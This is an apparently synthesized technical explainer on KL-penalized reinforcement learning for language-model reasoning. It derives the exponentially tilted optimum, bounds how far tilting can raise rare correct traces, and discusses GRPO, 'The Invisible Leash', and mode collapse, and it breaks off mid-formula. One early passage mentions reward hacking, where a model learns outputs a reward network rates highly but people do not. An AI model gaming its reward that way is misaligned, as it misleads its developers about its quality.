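# How far exponential reward tilting can raise the probability of rare correct reasoning traces

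## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it to improve step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check the final answer. Many versions of the method also penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model under both the reward and the penalty has an exact formula. Its probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This operation is called exponential tilting. It is relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can give a model solutions that it would almost never have found before, or whether it mostly makes the model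 more reliable at what it could already do.

### Traces, verifiers and a round of training

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a random draw from those probabilities picks the next token. A *trace* is one complete sampled response, reasoning and final answer together. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question x and a trace y with tokens y₁ to y_T,

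π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a trace with probability 0.36. A trace of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, whether the trace is right or wrong. Numbers this small are awkward to handle, so most calculations use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

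The *base model*, or reference model, written π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. The *verifier* is an automatic check that gives a trace reward 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For mathematics problems, the verifier compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, and for programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It added a second reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so a trace that reached the right answer by a bad argument earned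 as much as one with a good argument.

Each training step at DeepSeek used 32 new questions and 16 sampled traces per question, 512 traces in all. After the verifier scored the traces, the training algorithm adjusted the network's parameters to raise the probability of traces that scored better than the others for the same question and lower the probability of those that scored worse. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

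### Scoring a group of traces

The algorithm in that example was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced for an earlier mathematics model. An older and closely related method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this network and compares each trace with its siblings. The score of trace i, which the literature calls its advantage, is

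Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 8 of 16 traces are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct trace scores +1 and each incorrect one −1. If only one of the 16 is correct, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to about 0.24. The correct trace scores about +3.9 and each incorrect one about −0.26. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the hardest prompts can supply a strong training signal in this way.

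An update can reinforce a correct trace only if one is sampled. If all traces in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. A later section covers how often this happens for hard problems. Some implementations skip such groups. For example, the training runs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) kept a buffer of recent samples with nonzero advantage and updated the model only when the buffer held a full batch.

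To turn scores into an update, GRPO divides a trace's probability under the current model by its probability under the slightly older model that sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The two models differ because each round of sampling is used for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 traces at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last batch. GRPO also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move a trace's probability very far based on one sample.

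Two measures of success recur throughout the subject. The *success probability* of a problem, c, is the total probability that the base model gives to all correct traces for it. The quantity *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled traces is correct. For independent samples from the base model on a single problem it equals

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k.

With c = 0.01, pass@1 is 1%, pass@16 is about 15% and pass@100 is about 63%. On a benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the problems, and a large k can distinguish models with similar pass@1. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves each problem half the time. At k = 16, the first model's pass@k is still 50%, while the second's is above 99.9%.

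### Measuring the distance from the base model

The penalty usually measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. This is the average log ratio of one model's probabilities to another's, taken over samples from the first. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over y from π of [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

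Suppose a problem has only two outcomes, correct and incorrect. The base model gives them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and a trained model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. A model that always answered correctly would have a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The measure is not symmetric, and the divergence of the base model from the trained model is about 0.37 nats. The divergence of one model from another is zero only when the two agree exactly, and it is infinite if any outcome with positive probability under the first has probability zero under the second.

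Computing the penalty exactly would require summing over all possible traces, which is infeasible, but estimating it takes little computation. The standard method, described in Lambert's *Lecture 10* from a course on training language models, is to sample traces from the model in training, compute each token's log-probability under both that model and the base model, add up each model's log-probabilities over the trace, and take the difference between the two totals.

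### The objective, and the reasons for the penalty

The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward over traces from π, and β, the *penalty strength*, sets the price of a nat of divergence in units of reward. In the two-outcome example with β = 0.5, the base model itself earns 0.1, since it pays no penalty. The even split earns 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.51, about 0.24. The model that is always correct earns 1 − 0.5 · 2.30, about −0.15, so at this price perfection is not worth its cost.

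One reason for the penalty comes from training on human preferences, where another neural network computes the reward. Training can lead a model to produce responses that this network rates highly but people do not, which is called reward hacking. The penalty reduces this risk by limiting how far the model can move from the base model. Verifiers are harder to exploit in this way. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs.

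*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a different difficulty, which arises when a verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1. Without a penalty, every distribution that puts all its probability on correct traces earns exactly 1, so a model that always repeats one correct solution earns the same reward as one that keeps the full variety of the base model's correct solutions. Any positive β breaks this tie. Without the penalty, the objective also makes no reference to the base model, so the trained model can lose abilities that the reward does not test.

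Developers differ on whether to use the penalty. DeepSeek used one with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for reasoning models have no such penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In one project to train agents to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. The ideal solution derived next assumes a penalty and a fixed reference model, so it does not describe a run with β = 0.

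### The ideal solution

Putting the definition of KL divergence into the objective brings everything under one average:

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products do not in general add up to one, so let Z be their sum over all traces, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

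This is the *tilted distribution*. Replacing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by Z · π_tilt(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π_tilt) + β · log Z.

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_tilt. So the tilted distribution is the only maximizer, and the maximum value is β · log Z. This follows from the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and it holds for any reward with an upper limit.

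In the two-outcome example with β = 0.5, multiplying the correct outcome's probability of 0.1 by exp(2), about 7.39, gives 0.739. The incorrect outcome stays at 0.9 because exp(0) is 1. Dividing by the sum of these values, Z = 1.639, gives the ideal model a 0.45 probability of being correct. Its objective value is 0.247, slightly better than that of the even split. Dividing by Z reduces the correct outcome's gain from a factor of 7.39 to 4.5.

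With a 0/1 verifier, tilting multiplies the probabilities of all correct traces for a problem by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If one correct solution is a thousand times as likely as another under the base model, it is still a thousand times as likely after tilting. As β goes to 0, the tilted distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, the base model conditioned on being correct. Dymetman's example has five possible outputs with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives these three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and gives the other two probability 0.

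A real network cannot represent every distribution over traces. Among the distributions it can represent, maximising J still means minimising the KL divergence to the tilted distribution. The derivation does not show that a training run will get near this optimum, because it assumes that every trace counts, including those never sampled.

### Where the result comes from

This formula long predates language model fine-tuning. Statisticians call distributions of this tilted form exponential families, and physicists call them Boltzmann or Gibbs distributions. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies the underlying theorem with the Gibbs variational principle of probability theory.

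The version with a penalty for leaving a default behaviour came from control theory, the study of how best to steer a system. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves at random between states when left alone, and a controller that can rescale the transition probabilities but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The best transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones, each multiplied by an exponential of how good the next state is and then normalised. The set-up explicitly prevents the controller from giving positive probability to a transition that has probability zero without control. Kappen independently reached related results for systems in continuous time, and *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* traces the logarithmic transformation behind them to Schrödinger.

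A trace is a whole path through many states, and the closest precedent for its treatment here is *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009). The paper showed that the ideal distribution over complete paths is the uncontrolled distribution times the exponential of minus the total cost, again after normalisation. In one of its examples, single blocks move at random, and the task is to shift a tower of four blocks to another position. Kappen, Gómez and Opper solved it by conditioning the random moves on ending at the goal, which is how the filtered model is constructed too.

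For language models, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior, the exponential of the reward as the weight of evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. How far training can raise the probability of a rare trace then depends on how strong the evidence from the reward can be relative to the trace's very low prior probability.

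### Two meanings of β

The meaning of β varies between papers. Here it is always the penalty strength, so a large β keeps the model close to the base model and the exponent is r/β. Elsewhere β often stands for the inverse. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* calls β the inverse temperature and multiplies values by it inside the exponential, so a larger β means a stronger preference for high values. In *KL-learning* (2011), a paper on control problems of Todorov's kind, the optimal average cost likewise has a factor of 1/β where our convention would give β. Replacing β with 1/β converts such formulas to the convention used here. For a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the reward factor is exp(10), about 22,000, under our convention and exp(0.1), about 1.1, under the other. Other papers avoid the clash by setting β to 1 and scaling the reward instead,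 as Kappen and colleagues in effect do with their costs.

If β is fixed and the reward cannot exceed 1, the exponential factor has a fixed upper limit. The starting probability of a long trace is a product of hundreds or thousands of token probabilities, each below one. This product can be so small that the exponential factor may not be large enough to make up for it.

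## The largest factor by which tilting can raise a probability

Tilting changes a trace's probability from π_ref(y) to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The ratio of the new probability to the old one, exp(r(y)/β) / Z, is the trace's *multiplier*. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the multiplier is at most exp(R_max/β). The proof does not depend on any property of language models.

### The ceiling

The numerator of the multiplier, exp(r(y)/β), equals 1 for a trace with reward 0 and exp(R_max/β) for a trace with the full reward. Since the base probabilities add up to one, the normaliser Z is a weighted average of these exponentials, and an average lies between its smallest and largest terms:

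1 ≤ Z ≤ exp(R_max/β).

With a numerator of at most exp(R_max/β) and a denominator of at least 1,

π_tilt(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

The right-hand side is the *ceiling*. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, it is exp(10), about 22,000. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves such bounds, also by exponentiating the limit on the reward and averaging over the base distribution. Its parameter η corresponds to 1/β here.

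The ceiling also holds for any set of traces, such as all the correct ones or all those that use a particular lemma. A set's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, so if no member's probability grows more than 22,000-fold, neither does the sum. The smallest factor by which tilting can multiply a trace's probability is the smallest numerator over the largest denominator, exp(−R_max/β), so exact tilting never removes a trace entirely.

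The limit applies to the whole trace, regardless of its length. At β = 0.1, tilting can multiply a trace's probability by at most about 22,000, which would raise the thousand-token trace from 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻⁴². Spread evenly over the thousand tokens, that factor raises each token's probability by about 1%, from 0.9 to about 0.909.

A trace comes close to the 22,000-fold ceiling only if it earns the full reward and Z is close to 1, which means that the base model almost never earns any reward. If the base model often succeeds, Z is large and the multiplier is smaller. A model that already succeeds half the time, for example, can at most double its success rate.

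### Only differences in reward matter

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. If every reward rises by a, every exponential grows by the factor exp(a/β), Z grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The logarithmic form of the solution in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this easy to see:

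log π_tilt(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Subtracting this equation for one trace from the same equation for another cancels log Z, so tilting changes the gap between their log-probabilities by the difference in their rewards divided by β.

If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, tilting can raise a probability by a factor of at most exp((R_max − R_min)/β). Some developers score a correct answer +1 and an incorrect one −1, which gives a range of 2. At β = 0.1, the maximum factor is then exp(20), about 490 million. Switching from 0/1 to −1/+1 rewards changes the ideal solution in the same way as halving β, so the effect of a given β depends on the reward scale.

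A wider reward range does not always let tilting raise the probability of correct traces further. Suppose a developer, like DeepSeek, adds a second reward of 1 for correct formatting. Total rewards now run from 0 to 2, and the ceiling rises to exp(2/β). But if the base model already formats nearly all its responses correctly, nearly all of them earn at least 1, and Z is at least about exp(1/β). A correct, well-formatted trace then has a multiplier of at most about exp(2/β) / exp(1/β) = exp(1/β), which is the ceiling without the formatting reward.

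The ceiling also requires a lower limit on the reward, although for the ideal solution Dymetman requires only that the base model's average of exp(r/β) be finite. Scoring every wrong answer −100 instead of 0 would raise the ceiling's exponent from 1/β to 101/β. As the score for wrong answers falls further, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, as it does when β goes to 0.

### The odds of success under a 0/1 reward

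With a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, the average that defines Z has two terms. The base model produces correct traces with probability c, and these contribute exp(1/β) each. Incorrect traces contribute 1. Hence

Z = (1 − c) + c · exp(1/β).

The tilted model's success probability is c · exp(1/β) / Z, and its failure probability is (1 − c) / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z and leaves

odds of success after tilting = exp(1/β) · c / (1 − c).

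Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so odds of 1 correspond to 50% and odds of 9 to 90%. Tilting multiplies the odds by exactly exp(1/β), whatever c is. When success is rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the probability rises by nearly the same factor. When success is already almost certain, even a large increase in the odds changes the probability little.

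The table gives the success probability of the ideal solution for three base success probabilities and three values of β.

| Base success probability c | β = 0.1 (ceiling 2.2 × 10⁴) | β = 0.04 (ceiling 7.2 × 10¹⁰) | β = 0.001 (ceiling about 10⁴³⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 69% | 99.99999% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 99.999% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.002% | 98.6% | 100% |

The values in the last column fall short of 100% by less than one part in 10⁴²⁵. DeepSeek trained with that column's β but did not keep the reference model fixed.

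At β = 0.1, the problem with c = 10⁻⁹ gains almost the full factor of 22,000 and remains practically unsolved. The problem with c = 10⁻⁴ gains a factor of only about 6,900, because by then it succeeds 69% of the time. The multiplier for correct traces,

exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β)),

can exceed neither the ceiling nor 1/c, since no probability can exceed 1. It is also never less than half of the smaller of these two numbers. As a rule of thumb, then, the ceiling is the effective limit when c is below exp(−1/β). Above that, the ideal solution succeeds more often than it fails and has little left to gain.

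### The β that a given success rate requires

Solving the odds formula for β shows how small the penalty must be for a chosen success rate. Dymetman gives the general result. For a target rate μ,

β = 1 / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − c)/c)].

For a target of 50% the first logarithm is zero, leaving

β = 1 / ln((1 − c)/c).

The required β is about 0.109 for c = 10⁻⁴, 0.072 for c = 10⁻⁶ and 0.048 for c = 10⁻⁹. It depends on the logarithm of c, so squaring a small success probability only halves the required β. A problem that the base model solves once in 10¹² attempts needs a β of about 0.036, half the value for one that it solves once in a million. If the thousand-token trace above were the only correct one, a β of about 0.0095 would still give it a 50% chance. Most problems have many correct traces, so c is usually much larger than the probability of any one of them.

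The success rate rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of β. For c = 10⁻⁶, the ideal solution succeeds 1% of the time at β = 0.108 and 99% of the time at β = 0.054. If training reached the ideal solution, halving the penalty could therefore take such a problem from almost never solved to almost always solved.

Dymetman argues that the target success rate is easier to interpret than β, because the same β affects different base models so differently. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 for a base model that succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 for one that succeeds half the time. A base model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no tilting. The same is true of a training set with problems of mixed difficulty, where a single β implies a different target for each problem. Choosing β from a target requires an estimate of c, which Dymetman proposes to get by running the verifier on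 a batch of base-model samples. That is easy at c = 0.1, but at c = 10⁻⁶ a batch of ordinary size would probably contain no successes.

### Success as something bought at a price

The same results follow from treating KL divergence as a cost. The filtered model always succeeds, and it gives every correct trace 1/c times its base probability. The log ratio is therefore ln(1/c) for every trace that the filtered model can produce, and so is its average:

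KL(filtered model ‖ π_ref) = ln(1/c).

Full success on a problem with c = 10⁻⁶ thus requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model. The objective subtracts β for each nat, and the reward can rise by at most 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the largest possible gain in reward. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.55, and the filtered model scores about 0.45 higher than the base model. The two models score the same at a β of about 1/13.8, or 0.072, which is also the value at which the ideal solution succeeds half the time.

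Partial success costs less. Dymetman's formula for the cheapest way to reach a success rate μ is

cost(μ) = μ · ln(μ/c) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − c)).

For c = 10⁻⁶, a success rate of 50% requires a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, somewhat less than half that required for full success. The optimal success rate is the one at which a small further increase would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. The derivative of the divergence with respect to μ is ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − c)/c), and setting β times this derivative equal to 1 recovers the formula for β above. As μ approaches 1, the derivative grows without limit, so no positive β produces a success rate of exactly 100%.

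The maximum of the objective is β · log Z, the optimal distribution's expected reward minus its divergence penalty. Tilting multiplies the probability of a trace with reward r by exp(r/β) / Z, so the trace gains probability exactly when r exceeds β · log Z. Correct traces always exceed this threshold under a 0/1 verifier, but a trace that earns partial credit under graded rewards can fall below it and lose probability.

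Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use β · log Z as an estimate of a model's current accuracy on a problem. Their method takes the model that sampled the latest traces as the reference, and trains a separate function to predict Z for each problem. The link to accuracy comes from comparing the reference model's own score, which is simply its success probability, with the maximum:

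c = β · log Z − β · KL(π_ref‖π_tilt).

If the last term is small, β · log Z is close to c. Kim and colleagues estimated that the corresponding term averaged less than 0.004 for the model they were training, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They therefore dropped the term and used the estimates to select problems with an accuracy near 50%. The approximation requires the model to change very little between updates, and it fails badly for a single large tilt of a rare success. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts (c = 10⁻⁶) and β = 0.04, β · log Z is about 0.45.

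### Policies that are not the ideal solution

The ceiling applies to the exact tilted distribution, which a network may be unable to represent. The best policy it can represent may be very different, as a small example from Dymetman shows. Each sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. After optimisation at β = 0.1, it gave 97% of its probability to the sequence 0, 0, 0. Exact tilting would have kept the relative probabilities of all nine correct sequences, but six of them, which together hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability, fell to almost zero. An individual correct trace can therefore gain much more, or much less, than the odds formula implies.

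A weaker bound survives, and it applies to any policy π whose penalised objective is at least as high as the base model's. The base model pays no penalty, so its objective is its average reward. The condition J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) then means that

β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ R_max,

and dividing by β gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ R_max/β.

If a policy scores at least as well as the base model, its divergence penalty can be no larger than the greatest possible gain in reward. This follows from comparing the two scores, so it doesn't depend on what the network can represent. The bound holds for the best policy in any family that includes the base model, but it may not hold for a training run that ends with a worse score than it started with.

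The limit on divergence also limits the success probability p of the policy. Sorting traces into correct and incorrect can only reduce the KL divergence, because it discards whatever differences exist within each group. The divergence is therefore at least p · ln(p/c) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)). This expression is in turn at least p · ln(1/c) − ln 2, since the uncertainty of a two-way outcome never exceeds ln 2. Combining the two limits gives

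p ≤ (R_max/β + ln 2) / ln(1/c).

For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this formula allows a success rate of up to 77% at c = 10⁻⁶ and 52% at c = 10⁻⁹, whereas the ideal solution reaches only 2.2% and 0.002%. At c = 10⁻⁴ the formula gives more than 100%, so it doesn't limit the success rate.

Much of this slack comes from letting the policy spend the full reward whether or not it earns it. Under a 0/1 reward, a policy that succeeds with probability p gains only p − c, so its divergence is at most (p − c)/β. Since (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) is never less than c − p, it follows that p · ln(p/c) is at most (p − c) · (1/β + 1). Replacing p − c by the larger p and dividing by p gives

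p ≤ c · exp(1/β + 1).

So the total success probability of any such policy, restricted or not, can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7 times the ceiling. At β = 0.1, the limits become 6% for c = 10⁻⁶ and 0.006% for c = 10⁻⁹. The looser formula is still useful for graded rewards, where a policy can get most of its reward from partial credit and use it to make full solutions more likely.

Both bounds apply to a single problem. Training averages the objective over many problems, so a policy can beat the base model on average even if its divergence on one of them exceeds R_max/β. With a thousand equally weighted problems, the average divergence still cannot exceed R_max/β, but the divergence on one problem could in principle be a thousand times that limit. The ideal solution stays within the bounds on every problem because it tilts the responses to each one separately. A network, however, uses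 the same parameters for all problems, so what it learns from easier problems can raise its success on a hard one.

### The theory in "The Invisible Leash"

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why reinforcement learning might keep a model within the limits of its base model. One of its theorems states that training on the model's own samples cannot give positive probability to a trace that has probability zero under the base model. This almost never applies literally, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the final step of a language model's computation gives every token, and therefore every trace, a positive probability. A corollary compares pass@k for the base and trained models as k goes to infinity, but the base model's pass@k goes to 1 in that limit on any problem with c above zero.

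The first version of the paper, from July 2025, also included a bound for traces with very small but positive probability. The bound contains the term √(2δ), where δ limits the KL divergence. Such terms come from Pinsker's inequality, by which the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL). At δ = 0.01, the term is already 0.14, which would allow a success with a base probability of 10⁻⁶ to become 140,000 times as likely. The two-outcome KL formula allows a success rate of only about 0.16% for the same 0.01 nats. Once δ reaches 0.5, √(2δ) is 1 and rules out no success rate, although a rise from 10⁻⁶ to 50% requires 6.2 nats. The bound is therefore uninformative in the cases where it matters most. An additive error term cannot replace the ceiling, which limits the ratio of two probabilities however small they are.

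An earlier version of the paper also argued that tilting always reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The proof relied on the equation

entropy of π_tilt = entropy of π_ref − KL(π_tilt‖π_ref).

This is correct if the base model gives every outcome the same probability, but not in general. The paper also suggested that tilting could lower the probability of rare correct traces until the total probability of success fell. That cannot happen under a 0/1 reward, because tilting multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, which is at least 1.

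In Appendix F of the revised version, Wu and colleagues take a different position and derive the same multiplier as above, common to all correct traces (their β is the inverse). The success probability of a single sample therefore never falls, and if the samples are independent, neither does pass@k for any k.

The appendix also has a counterexample to the earlier claim about entropy. A base model produces a correct response with probability 0.1 and an incorrect one with probability 0.9. Tilting with a penalty strength of 1/ln 9, about 0.46, multiplies the odds of success by 9, which makes the two responses equally likely and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Applying the same tilt to a model that starts with equal probabilities raises the probability of the correct response to 0.9, and entropy falls to 0.325. Tilting thus increases entropy as it raises the probability of a rare success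 towards 50%, and decreases entropy as the success becomes dominant.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reweighting can make solutions from the tail of the base model practical to sample. With their sampling budget of 8,192 attempts per problem, a model needs a success probability of about 0.00037 per attempt to have a 95% chance of solving a problem at least once. At β = 0.1, exact tilting raises a c of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to this level. Without tilting, the base model would have a 0.014% chance of solving the same problem with the same budget. In the paper's experiments, however, some trained models solved fewer problems than their base models at large k. Exact tilting of each problem under a 0/1 reward cannot cause such a loss, so the loss must come from differences between actual training and the ideal solution.

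## Rare traces, rare methods and rare successes

The ceiling, exp(R_max/β), limits the factor by which a probability can grow, so the highest probability that tilting can reach depends on the starting probability. For a hard problem, this could be the probability of one exact trace, of all correct traces that use one method, or of all correct traces, which is the success probability c. These can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and comparing the ceiling with the wrong one can make a problem look hopeless when the base model already solves it.

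### Any particular long trace is rare

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.24 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1/1.24, or about 0.81. Wu and colleagues computed the perplexity, under two small models, of reasoning traces that two much larger and stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote for competition problems. DeepSeek had trained the first small model, the base model, to imitate R1's output. The second, ProRL, is the base model after a long run of reinforcement learning. The table groups the questions by which small model solved them at least once in 8,192 attempts. Each cell gives the perplexity under the base model, then under ProRL.

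| Which model solved the question | Author of the trace | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 / 1.39 | 1.17 / 1.25 |
| Base model only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 / 2.12 | 1.51 / 1.83 |
| ProRL only | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1.41 / 1.28 |
| ProRL only | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 1.65 / 1.38 |
| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 / 2.20 | 1.62 / 1.94 |
| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 / 14.91 | 5.98 / 9.55 |

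On the AIME questions that only the base model solved, R1's traces have a perplexity of 1.24 under the base model. A 5,000-token trace at that perplexity has a probability of 1.24⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷. Even a β of 0.001, which can raise a probability by at most a factor of about 10⁴³⁴, could not make that trace likely. Yet the base model solved these questions without tilting. If c were below 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a question, 8,192 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, so c for these questions is probably not much smaller than that.

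Other correct traces account for the difference. Rewording a sentence, renaming a variable or swapping two independent steps produces a new trace with the same answer. A solution with 100 places where either of two wordings works has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, and a trace of several thousand tokens has many more such places.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the base model's traces averaged 5,700 tokens with an average entropy of 0.42 nats per token, or about 2,400 nats per trace. As a rough estimate, a typical trace therefore had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁴⁰, yet 85% of the traces were correct. For a problem with c = 0.85, the filtered model would multiply the probability of each correct trace by only 1.18. A model that always succeeds and keeps the base model's variety therefore still gives each of its solutions a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁴⁰.

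The perplexity of a reference solution partly indicates how difficult a question is. In the table, perplexity is highest for the questions that neither model solved, and training lowered it on the questions that ProRL gained and raised it on those that ProRL lost. But perplexity does not determine whether a model succeeds. The base model solved AIME questions on which Sonnet's traces had a perplexity of 1.70, but missed OlympiadBench questions on which it was lower, at 1.65.

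The changes in perplexity are also far larger than exact tilting at an ordinary β could produce. At β = 0.1, tilting can change the log-probability of a whole trace by at most 10 nats. Over 5,000 tokens, that is 0.002 nats per token, which changes perplexity by about 0.2%. The smallest change in the table is about 7%. ProRL periodically resets its reference model, so this limit does not apply to the run as a whole, but changes this large suggest that training altered how the network writes in general.

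### A common method limits the gain of a rare one

Suppose a base model solves a geometry problem in 30% of its attempts, using coordinates in 29.7% and a short symmetry argument in 0.3%. All correct traces share one multiplier, which cannot exceed 1/c, so none of them can become more than about 3.3 times as likely, however small β is. The symmetry argument can therefore rise to at most 1% of attempts, and coordinates to at most 99%.

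Now suppose that the coordinate calculation no longer fits within the token limit, so only the symmetry argument succeeds. Its base probability is still 0.3%, but c is now 0.003 instead of 0.3. At β = 0.1 its multiplier is about 328, and the ideal solution uses it in 98.5% of attempts. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but the multiplier was smaller in the first case because the coordinate calculation, which was more likely to begin with, earned the same reward.

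That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer to this problem, but it does matter if the rare method is the one that also works on harder problems, or if the user wants several different solutions. It also means that a rise in accuracy on a problem with a common solution is weak evidence of how far training can promote an unusual one.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that tilting preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with equal rewards. Weakening the penalty can make both more common, but the rarer one stays rarer by the same factor. Better exploration would not change this, because the result already assumes perfect optimisation.

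The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference here. If the penalty uses the divergence of the base model from the trained model, the ideal probabilities become

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant that makes them add up to one. Two traces with the same reward have the same denominator, so their ratio again stays as it was. This runs against a common intuition that the reversed divergence spreads probability over all good answers. That intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that it need not carry over to a flexible model that can fit its target closely.

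With unequal rewards, β decides which response wins. Two responses are equally likely in the usual ideal solution if

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

In one simulation, the more likely of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05. The less likely one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the optimised policies did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

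At very small β, slight differences in reward become decisive. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same base probability. In the geometry example, a bonus of 0.46 for the symmetry argument would make the two methods equally common at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0046 would be enough, and a bonus of 0.1 would leave almost no coordinate solutions. Adding even a small bonus for short or neat answers may therefore greatly change the mix of methods.

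### Paying more for rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same condition to design a reward under which all good answers become equally likely. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good response with the highest base probability. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

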